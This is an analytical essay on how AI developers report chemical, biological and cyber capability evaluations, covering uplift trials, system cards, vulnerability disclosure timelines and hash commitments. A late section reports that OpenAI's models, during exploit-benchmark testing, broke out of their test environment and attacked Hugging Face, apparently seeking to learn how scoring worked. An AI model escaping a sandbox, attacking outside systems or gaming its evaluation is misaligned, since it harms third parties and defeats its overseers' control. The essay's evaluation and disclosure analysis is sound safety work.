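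Anthropic had also stated that a fivefold rise would indicate significant additional risk. Ho and Berg tried to work out what that meant. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold rise would require a score of 125%. If the maximum was 100%, no result could have reached the threshold. The card also gave a threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift", without a formula. Ho and Berg guessed that raw uplift was the gain divided by the score with AI. On that reading the two thresholds are the same, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and a perfect score would still fall short.

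Anthropic could have cleared this up by publishing the range of possible scores, which would not have helped attackers. It had a much better reason to withhold the rubric, which assessed the key steps of acquiring a weapon.

Later that year Anthropic reported a trial in which specialists wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. A ratio like this needs both scores beside it, because doubling a score could mean going from 5% to 10%, which is still a failure, or from 45% to 90%, which is close to a complete answer.

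### The Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a developer can report without describing a weapon. Anthropic assessed the model against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

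More than a dozen specialists used the model to explore how someone might design, produce and release a weapon. They rated its help on a scale from 0, no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

Anthropic treats a median expert rating of 2 or more as a sign of CB-1 ability, and the model reached that. The company applied its stronger safeguards but said it is hard to be confident whether any model passes the threshold. The sign for CB-2 is a top rating from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. With more than a dozen experts, that means about five.

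These harmless details reveal a weakness in the rule. Only two of the specialists worked on chemical weapons, so even if both had given the model the top rating, they would have been one short of the minimum, whether Anthropic counted them separately or with the biologists. The numerical rule therefore could not have raised an alarm about chemistry alone. The verdict may still well be right, since the card also relies on the chemists' written findings, which matched the biologists'.

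Anthropic also ran two uplift trials. In one, biologists with doctorates constructed catastrophic scenarios, and no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts who attempted the same task consistently produced largely feasible plans. That comparison is essential because it shows that the task was possible, so the participants' failures were informative.

In the other trial, specialists wrote a laboratory protocol for a virus that the card's overview describes only as "challenging (but published)". According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online digest of the card, the protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. No protocol was complete. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than those written with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so a difference of one failure may be chance. Mythos Preview's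 average was 2.3 failures lower than Opus 4.6's but only 1.3 lower than Opus 4.5's.

Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. If it compared each model with the previous year's, every comparison could show a small gain while the total kept growing. Anthropic also concedes that, on a very literal reading of its policy, many models already give "significant help" towards CB-2 by making skilled people more productive, and says it will probably rewrite the policy. A reader who saw only "below CB-2" would not know how much that verdict depends on the definition.

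The card explains why some earlier tests are missing. Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated several, expert red-teaming had replaced another, and Anthropic had found possible faults in the tasks and scoring of a third kind. None of these reasons involves security. Stating them takes a sentence or two and keeps readers from suspecting that an alarming result was left out.

### Later cards and one outside reading

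Anthropic's verdict became less certain within two months. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Stating this uncertainty helps people plan for the next model without giving attackers anything they could use.

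*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 forum post, assesses the evidence for a later version. The reviewers agree that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but object that the conclusion depends too heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people, with only three on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, an RNA design task, gave the model too small a budget. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the small units of text that models process. At the prices the reviewers quote, the tokens cost about $50 and the human time $300 to $750. They put the human advantage at two to ten times, but those prices alone would give six to fifteen, so the estimate is rough. Anthropic could answer the criticism by showing how the score changes with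 a larger budget. Outsiders could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the time limit and the token budget.

A short note about test conditions can prevent serious misunderstandings. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a newer model, includes a note under its table of scores explaining that the public models were tested with safeguards on unless stated otherwise, so their results don't show the most those models can do.

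### A report too thin to interpret

Meta's April 2025 report on its Llama 4 models gives very little detail about weapons-related testing. Ho and Berg found only that Meta claimed to have tested the models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, and that this included red-teaming. The Future of Life Institute lists no uplift trial with novices for Meta, though some readers have taken the report to describe one with unpublished results. Ho and Berg also mention a text-based uplift trial for the earlier Llama 3, which may have caused the confusion.

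A reader therefore can't tell from the Llama 4 report whether a trial took place or what the results were. Meta could have made this clear by reporting the number of participants, the type of task and the average scores. The omission matters more for Llama than for Claude, because anyone can download a Llama model.

### What one pair of scores can show

Zhang and colleagues, who found that AI helped novices on biology tests done on a computer, published a much fuller summary. The study had 57 novices in two cohorts. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, and usually did one long computing task each. The paper names the eight test sets that the questions came from.

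The paper's impact statement acknowledges the attention hazard and justifies publication by "informed openness", citing the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, among others. The statement's argument is that concealment would hold back the people who manage the risk, which is a good reason to publish these results. But the statement doesn't describe a finding that the researchers would have withheld, so the argument isn't a general test of what to publish.

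On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 with only the internet. These scores give a gain of 22.6 percentage points, or a more than fivefold increase. The gain in points is safer to quote than the ratio. Random guessing scores at most about 6%, so the internet group may have done no better than guessing, and dividing by such a small number produces a large ratio.

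Novices with AI scored slightly higher than virologists who used the internet, whose published score was 0.222. But the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so a fair comparison also needs the novices' time limit.

The same kind of arithmetic corrects the paper's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The researchers give the range around that figure as a range for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so 5% accuracy means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which means 18% accuracy. That agrees with the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%, so accuracy rose about 3.5-fold.

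Readers can't tell from the two averages how many answers were scored. With 30 independent answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, and with 100 it would be about 10. The gap of 22.6 points exceeds both, so AI very probably helped. The true margin is wider, because the answers to the written tests came from ten people and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The averages also don't show whether all ten people improved or only a few, or whether anyone could have used the answers in a laboratory.

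Percentages without counts cause a similar problem elsewhere in the paper. Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of the participants with AI tried to verify its answers and that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. No whole number of people out of 57 or fewer gives 83.1%. Both figures fit a total of 77, as do three others in the same passage. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, such as once per test set, in which case the 89.6% doesn't mean that nine people in ten had no trouble. Printing "69 of 77" and explaining the 77 would have made clear what the percentage measures.

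### Three developers' reports against STREAM

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets readers compare developers' summaries item by item. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, does this for three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard. Usually two of the researchers scored each test separately, then all three settled their differences and invited the companies to object. The comparison covers benchmarks but not uplift trials or red-teaming, and McCaslin helped write the standard it applies.

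| Report | Criteria at least partly met for its best-documented test | A detail it gave | A detail it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 | How OpenAI had rewritten a multiple-choice test as an open-ended one | How its choice of an easier answer format affected the virology test |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 11 of 23 | Human scores on the virology test | A sample from a private set of 33 questions |
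| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Margins of error on the virology test | Human scores |

A developer that copied the best practice from all three reports would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully. None of the reports met the other seven, which include providing a sample question, fully describing how evaluators drew out the model's ability, and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Security concerns might explain the first two omissions, although a developer can redact a sample question. They can't explain the third, because a statement like "we would change our view if novices with the model matched experts" contains no information about a weapon.

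The virology test shows how much a missing detail can change the way readers interpret a result. OpenAI asked models to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later asked them to identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's choice of format was reasonable, because its report came out before SecureBio published its recommended format. But a reader who didn't know that OpenAI had used the easier format would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

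The researchers added human scores to Gemini's chart, which showed that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They note that the virology comparison favors the model, because the human score came from the harder format of the test and Gemini's from the easier one.

### What a good summary contains

The gaps in these reports suggest a list of items to report that fits almost any uplift study or expert red-team exercise. Each item is safe to publish in nearly all cases.

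- The number of people in each group, their training, and how the researchers assigned them.
- What the comparison group could use, including the year of its tools.
- The model version, the state of its safeguards, and the time and computing budget the evaluators allowed.
- The kind of task, with a harmless or redacted example, and how long people had for it.
- The lowest and highest possible scores, and whether an expert could reach the top.
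- Each group's score with its margin of error and the number of answers behind it, as well as any ratio.
- The result that would have caused concern, and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the data.
- Changes made along the way, such as a replaced model, a corrected rubric or an abandoned test.
- A description of what the report withholds, with a reason for each omission and the name of any outsider who has read it.
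- The kind of attacker the conclusion covers, and what would change it.

If a result points to a weakness, a team can give a range instead of an exact figure until that weakness is fixed. The other results usually fit on a single page.

A summary-only report usually has to leave out breakdowns by stage and lists of common errors. Readers may want more than "participants failed at several points," but a report can make that statement precise without identifying the failures by giving the number of critical failures per plan, as Anthropic did.

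### Whether hazard explains the missing detail

Ho and Berg accept that security justifies some of the secrecy around biological tests, but think security is "unlikely to be the full story". Developers often leave out details that seem important and harmless to publish, such as the range of scores, whether evaluators tried hard enough to draw out a model's ability, and who did the red-teaming. They also have a motive to test weakly or report little, because an alarming result brings extra safeguards and delays. Ho and Berg say that outsiders can do little except trust the company about most of the unpublished tests.

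In mid-2025, developers differed widely in how much detail they published. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The biology section of that OpenAI report was much shorter than those in the company's previous reports. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Only Anthropic stated a threshold for particular tests, so Ho and Berg could criticise its threshold but no other company's. A company that discloses more will attract more criticism of this kind, and readers should allow for that when they compare reputations.

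Reports also have gaps for ordinary reasons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* mentions that companies sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release, and that published questions can end up in later models' training data. These reasons explain short reports and missing questions, but not why a company would omit the highest possible score when it has that figure on file.

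A stronger version of the complaint is that policy shouldn't rest on evidence that nobody outside the company can inspect. This has some merit, because a government that bases rules on a private trial can't check whether the trial was sound. A firm might also benefit from alarm if it leads to rules that burden smaller competitors or makes a product sound impressive.

But ignoring such evidence is also a decision, and sometimes a worse one. Ho and Berg think the tests of Claude Opus 4 were weak evidence that the model could help amateurs build a weapon, but they still judged Anthropic largely justified in switching on its stronger safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule the danger out. A company can reverse such a precaution if better evidence arrives. Laws are harder to reverse and bind people who never saw the trial, so it seems reasonable to ask that someone independent inspect the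 evidence before a law is passed.

Outsiders can inspect the data behind a risk decision without that data being published. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, SecureBio has reported on a recent Anthropic risk report after seeing all the non-public data behind the risk decision and getting answers to follow-up questions. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers want this kind of outside review for every major release. They found no sign of one for the chemical and biological claims about Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had given outsiders an early version of the model to examine for other risks.

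### Transcripts in a newspaper

Some findings reach the public without a study. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from April, describes conversations between chatbots and specialists, several of whom were working for the developers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who had tested an unreleased model for an AI company, said it explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics in case they inspired an attack.

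Relman also declined to name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Unlike withholding the pathogen's name, which denies an attacker a starting point, this mainly protects the company. Relman said the company had added some safeguards after his tests but that he thought them insufficient. Readers can't find out which product he meant or press its maker for an answer. A developer that hires outside testers could let them name the model once it has fixed the problem.

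Other specialists were less guarded. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared transcripts from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld some he considered too dangerous. The article names the three products and gives the subjects of several conversations, including one method of spreading a biological agent. It also reports that an older version of one chatbot still discussed a threat that the newer version would not. An attacker learns more from these passages than from all of Relman's comments.

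The companies replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its experts had found that the Gemini chats contained public information, and that its newest models no longer answered the more serious requests. The Times had shown the transcripts to seven experts. One called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. A third doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people.

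The panel was a sensible substitute for publishing the transcripts, and The Star disclosed that it is suing OpenAI. But it doesn't report how many of the seven panelists considered each conversation dangerous, or how many conversations the specialists had to try before they got these. More than a dozen worrying replies would suggest very weak safeguards if they came from 20 attempts, but not if they came from 5,000. The transcripts also don't measure uplift, because there was no comparison group.

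Esvelt defended publicity by arguing that companies can't fix problems that no expert has pointed out to them. That is a good argument for telling the companies, which he could do privately and which consultants are paid to do. The argument for telling everyone else is that public scrutiny gives companies a reason to act, and naming the company serves that purpose better than describing the method.

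### Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

Developers also have evidence from real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

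Anthropic says it is withholding the names of the institutions, the countries where the work took place, and the specific agents and techniques. It explains that the people involved are working scientists, that it doesn't claim they intended harm, and that naming them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. In the same report's sections on espionage and surveillance, the company names countries and links some operations to state agencies. The difference is defensible because the biological cases rest on a judgement about research that might equally be used to develop a vaccine, and a wrong accusation could ruin a career.

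Despite its promise about the agents, the report names the virus in one case study and gives the type of virus in two others, together with the properties the researchers wanted to change. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* repeated all three. A scientist in the field might recognise a project from the combination of virus, aim and type of institution. Reviewers would have caught this by checking for identifying details as they do in a methods section. The phrase "a virus that spreads between people or animals" would have supported the company's argument nearly as well.

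Anthropic also uses "uplift" more loosely in this report, to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth. In one biological case, it estimates that Claude gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning, partly because Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models. Nobody did the same research without Claude, so the estimate is an informed opinion about one user and can't be compared with the ratios from a trial.

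Short summaries lose some of the care in the original. Anthropic wrote that laboratory-style evaluations provide evidence of a model's ability but can't demonstrate that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* applied both parts of that statement to the five cases. Those cases are the company's evidence of real use, so the mistake reverses their role in the argument. A report likely to receive press coverage should state its main limitation in one sentence that can be understood correctly when quoted alone.

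Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity. This figure, which Scripps News highlighted, may be the most useful number in the report. To interpret it, a reader would need to know how many biology users the company screened, what counted as concerning, and how many of the 35 appeared innocent on closer review. An outside specialist could review a sample of the 35 in confidence and report how often they agreed with Anthropic's judgement.

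## Publishing cyber findings

Programmers can fix a software flaw, so a detail that would help an attacker today may be nearly useless in four months. People who publish cyber studies therefore have to decide both whether and when to release such details. By contrast, a biologist who decides that a method is too dangerous to publish usually has to withhold it permanently.

Security researchers were using coordinated vulnerability disclosure long before AI models could find flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a repair or a deadline. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, the practice has developed over three decades, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the guide that much of the field follows.

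### From private report to public detail

The finder first confirms that the flaw is real, then reports it privately to the maintainers, the company or volunteers who look after the software. A good report lists the affected versions and explains how to reproduce the problem. The maintainers check the report, then write and release a repair (a patch). The finder sets a deadline at the start, because otherwise maintainers could leave the flaw unfixed for years without users knowing about it.

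A patch protects only the people who install it, and it may have to pass through several companies before it reaches them. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, describes an "upstream patch gap" in which, for example, a chip maker has a fix ready but the companies that use its chips haven't yet added it to their products. Many people who find flaws therefore wait a few weeks after a patch is released before they publish technical details.

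The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' vulnerability reports to vendors and allows 120 days for a fix. Project Zero allows 90 days, as does Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline.

| Finder | Deadline for a repair | After a repair | Public notice before a repair |
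|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | Waits 30 days if the repair came before the deadline | Vendor, product and dates, within about a week |
| Anthropic | 90 days, plus 14 on request if a repair is under way; 7 days for a critical flaw that attackers are already using | Usually waits 45 days before giving full technical details | A coded entry in a public list, later with a severity rating |
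| OpenAI | None | Usually publishes only if the maintainers consent | Usually none |

If maintainers fix a flaw 60 days after the report, Project Zero would publish on day 90 and Anthropic on about day 105. OpenAI would publish when the maintainers agreed, but it can publish without their consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainers don't respond.

OpenAI's approach avoids exposing users just because a small project is slow, but outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI is late. Anthropic's deadline lets outsiders check. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its public list, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted ten findings that were more than 90 days old and still unrevealed, with another 168 due in the next 30 days.

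VulnCheck also thought the policy contradicted itself. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever comes first, yet it generally waits 45 days after a patch to publish full technical details. The two statements are compatible if "details" in the first means a short notice, but Anthropic should say so.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that Chinese regulations have since 2021 prohibited researchers from publishing vulnerability details before a fix is available. They also prohibit sharing those details with any overseas organisation except the vendor. Researchers in China therefore can't use a publication deadline to pressure a slow vendor.

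### Which AI findings have something to repair

Coordinated disclosure suits a study in which a model finds a flaw in someone else's program, because the researchers can tell the maintainer and wait for a patch, but it is less suited to weaknesses in the AI model itself. The Frontier Model Forum advises telling the developer first and others after a repair. It is harder to know when that repair is complete, because a model that has learned to refuse one wording may still accept a similar one. *FLARE-AI* also warns that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for many flaws specific to machine learning.

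If a study finds that a model is generally good at attacking computers, the developer has nothing to patch and can only limit who uses the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected companies and open-source developers under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first.

### When models find flaws faster than people repair them

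The usual deadlines are meant for reports that arrive at a rate maintainers can handle. Anthropic writes that while its researchers were confirming one flaw in the Firefox browser and reporting it to the browser's maker, Mozilla, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send all their findings in bulk without checking each one.

Mozilla has staff for this work, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that a model can produce reports quickly, but maintainers still have to reproduce each defect, decide whether an attacker could use it, and choose who may see the details. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

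Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without being checked by the outside firms. Only 1,862 of the firms' confirmed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 confirmed findings were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it lacks the capacity to report.

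About 12% of the reported flaws had a known repair, which is typical of bulk reporting. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, finds that maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of bulk reports, and that this was already the case before language models. Companies repairing their own products do much better. Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in 2020–2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It fixed those that named an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days.

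These figures suggest that the problem lies mainly with understaffed projects, where a strict 90-day rule could do harm. If maintainers received reports of 1,000 flaws on one day and repaired 120 before the deadline, publishing on schedule would expose the other 880. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises an article by the cybersecurity policy specialist Melissa Hathaway. She calls for governments, vendors and emergency-response organisations to coordinate repairs on a large scale, and for sustained investment in automated repair.

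Anthropic's process has changed under this pressure. In its March policy, Anthropic says its reports generally reflect findings that a human security researcher has confirmed. The dashboard warns that the 3,225 direct reports may contain false positives, though maintainers had asked to receive some of them unchecked. November's totals were lower than October's in three categories because, as *About this dashboard* explains, Anthropic had discovered that many of its findings were duplicates.

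### Proving a finding before revealing it

Secrecy during the repair period makes a developer's claims hard to check. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) announced that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious flaws, but they could describe very few because more than 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. To support the claim, they reported that human reviewers had given 89% of 198 reports exactly the same severity rating as the model. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the same agreement may not hold for the rest.

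For 15 documents that they couldn't yet release, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like this:

1. The researchers write the finding down in a file.
2. They run the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. They used one called SHA-3.
3. They publish only that string, the hash.
4. After the repair, they publish the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and see whether the result matches.

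Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash, a property called pre-image resistance, so publishing the hash does not reveal the file's contents. Another property, collision resistance, keeps the researchers from preparing two files with the same hash and choosing between them later.

A commitment proves that a particular file existed when the hash appeared, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it proves nothing about the contents and that the file could be empty. Readers can't check the contents until the reveal, which Carlini and colleagues promised within 135 days of reporting each flaw (90 days plus 45). Their post doesn't give the report dates, so outsiders can't calculate when each reveal is due.

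Commitments also allow selective reporting, since a developer could publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the impressive files. Anthropic's later public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November, reduces this risk by keeping every hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays, with a label. Before a maintainer hears about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it adds the severity ratings, and when the disclosure window closes, it lists the project and the type of flaw.

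The date in the ledger comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can verify only when the hash became public, for instance from an archived copy of the page.

Weapons researchers could use the same method for things other than software. A team could publish a hash of its scoring rules and danger threshold before an uplift trial, then reveal them with the results to show that it hadn't moved the threshold. Anyone could uncover a short statement by hashing "20%", "21%" and so on until one matched, but adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. A biological question set might never become public, but an outside examiner could confirm in private that the questions matched the original hash.

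### A network attack reported as steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, avoided most of these difficulties by testing models on networks it had built itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

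Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. These figures are useful for measuring how far the model got, and they contain no instructions for the attack.

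AISI stated that its test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it couldn't tell whether the model could also attack well-defended ones. It also reported that the model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary computing part, so AISI warned that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

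A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the model's rise from 3 to 6 between versions is weak evidence of improvement. Two equally capable versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least three completions in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The "Cooling Tower" result is more informative because no model had completed it before.

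AISI named the models and gave exact counts. The Frontier Model Forum's biology tiers might discourage that level of detail for an alarming result, but it seems right here, because an attacker who learns that a model completes 22 steps of an invented exercise still has to find a way into a real network.

### Invented systems, repaired flaws and live software

An invented network is safe to write about because nobody depends on it, but the researchers decide how hard it is to attack, and it may lack the defences of a real one. Researchers can make tests more realistic by using old versions of real programs with flaws that the maintainers have since fixed. These exercises test whether a model can use a flaw to take control of a program, while the cyber questions in WMDP test knowledge.

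*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes two such collections. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. ExploitGym uses 898 from a wider range of software, including the Linux operating system. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control in 21 of the 41 cases. On ExploitGym, it succeeded through the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

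Mythos Preview captured the target in another 69 ExploitGym tasks by some other route. The benchmark's rules sensibly exclude these captures from the main score. An unintended route might rely on a flaw that still exists in current versions, so researchers should rule that out before they release transcripts.

Repaired flaws are public, so a model may have read about them in training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. A third collection, SCONE-bench, covers programs that manage cryptocurrency. It reduces this problem by including only 12 attacks, all reported after the models' training data ended. The models attack a simulated copy, and the result is measured in dollars. Mythos Preview's result was $35 million, a figure that depends heavily on which 12 programs the researchers included.

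Looking for unknown flaws in current software is the strongest test of whether a model can do something new, and it finds flaws that maintainers can repair. Carlini and colleagues chose it mainly because it tests for new abilities. They ran copies of the programs on isolated computers, so the search put no outside system at risk. After the search, each flaw must be kept secret and someone must handle a report about it.

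| Test | Can researchers publish details at once? | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented network | Usually | May be easier than a real one |
| Repaired flaws | Mostly | The model may remember the answer |
| Current software | Only after disclosure | Outsiders can't check most results for months |

However, a test can cause harm even if its material is harmless. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which uses already repaired flaws, when the models broke out of the test environment and into another company's systems.

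### The Hugging Face reports

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several organisations have published accounts of the break-in, each with a different level of detail.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on 21 July in a notice that it later extended with dated updates, so readers could see what it had said at each stage. On 29 July, OpenAI added that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check its understanding of what had happened, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour.

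Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI followed on 26 August with a 37-page report. METR and Redwood published 91 pages the same day. Forlini (2026) compared the documents in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, written for Fortune. Hugging Face's account is a few pages shorter than OpenAI's but includes lines of code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI's is almost entirely text, with a technical timeline at the end.

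OpenAI's report admits some embarrassing facts, including that the company didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened and that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's shorter summary, also states that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

The report omits code, the actual messages the agents exchanged, and the prompt that set them to work. Security is a reasonable explanation for omitting code, though Hugging Face had already published some. It is a weaker explanation for omitting the messages, since OpenAI's staff had shown examples at a security conference on 5 August, and weaker still for the prompt. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use or change. Readers don't know which OpenAI did, so they can't judge how far the instructions contributed to the behaviour.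 OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about this.

METR and Redwood could go further because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They published totals (1,200 agents, 70,000 messages, about 700 agents that joined the attack). They also concluded from the transcripts that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, which corrected press accounts that had assumed the agents wanted the test's answers. Readers can understand and use that finding without knowing how the agents got into the system.

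The outside report's main limit was its scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach began in May. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks.

### The case for telling defenders more

People who protect computer systems often want more detail sooner. They need to know whether they use the affected software, how to protect it until a patch arrives, and what an attack would look like in their logs. Keeping findings inside a small group leaves everyone else unprepared. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing. According to Tech Brew, the partners had originally asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic later loosened the agreements so they could share important findings.

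A stronger argument is that secrecy no longer protects users for long, because if one company's model can find a flaw, another model probably can too. The Decoder describes a case in which outsiders independently found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The article recommends deadlines shorter than 90 days. Patches can also reveal a flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built working attacks from little more than a flaw's public identifier and its patch, which weakens the protection that a 45-day wait gives to people who haven't updated.

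The evidence for an emergency is mixed. *SoK* finds that the time from disclosure to attack hasn't shortened noticeably. But CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only when it has reliable evidence, so data from that catalogue would miss unnoticed attacks. The low repair rate for bulk reports is a more serious objection to shorter deadlines. Publishing sooner helps users only if they can act on the information, and most of those flaws have no patch.

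The two sides disagree less if they separate warning that a flaw exists from explaining how to exploit it. Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has named the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding technical details. Willis calls such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The project's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports in November 2026, including one made to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

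Even a product name could now help an attacker who has a capable model, because it shows where to search. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of a thousand runs on one operating system at under $20,000. Naming an Apple operating system gives little help, since attackers study it anyway, but naming a small library that nobody had thought to examine could help a great deal. Project Zero's notices therefore suit large vendors, while Anthropic's practice of hiding the project's name is safer for small ones. Once attacks have begun, defenders need the signs of an attack and any workaround immediately, and Anthropic's policy allows earlier publication for that purpose.
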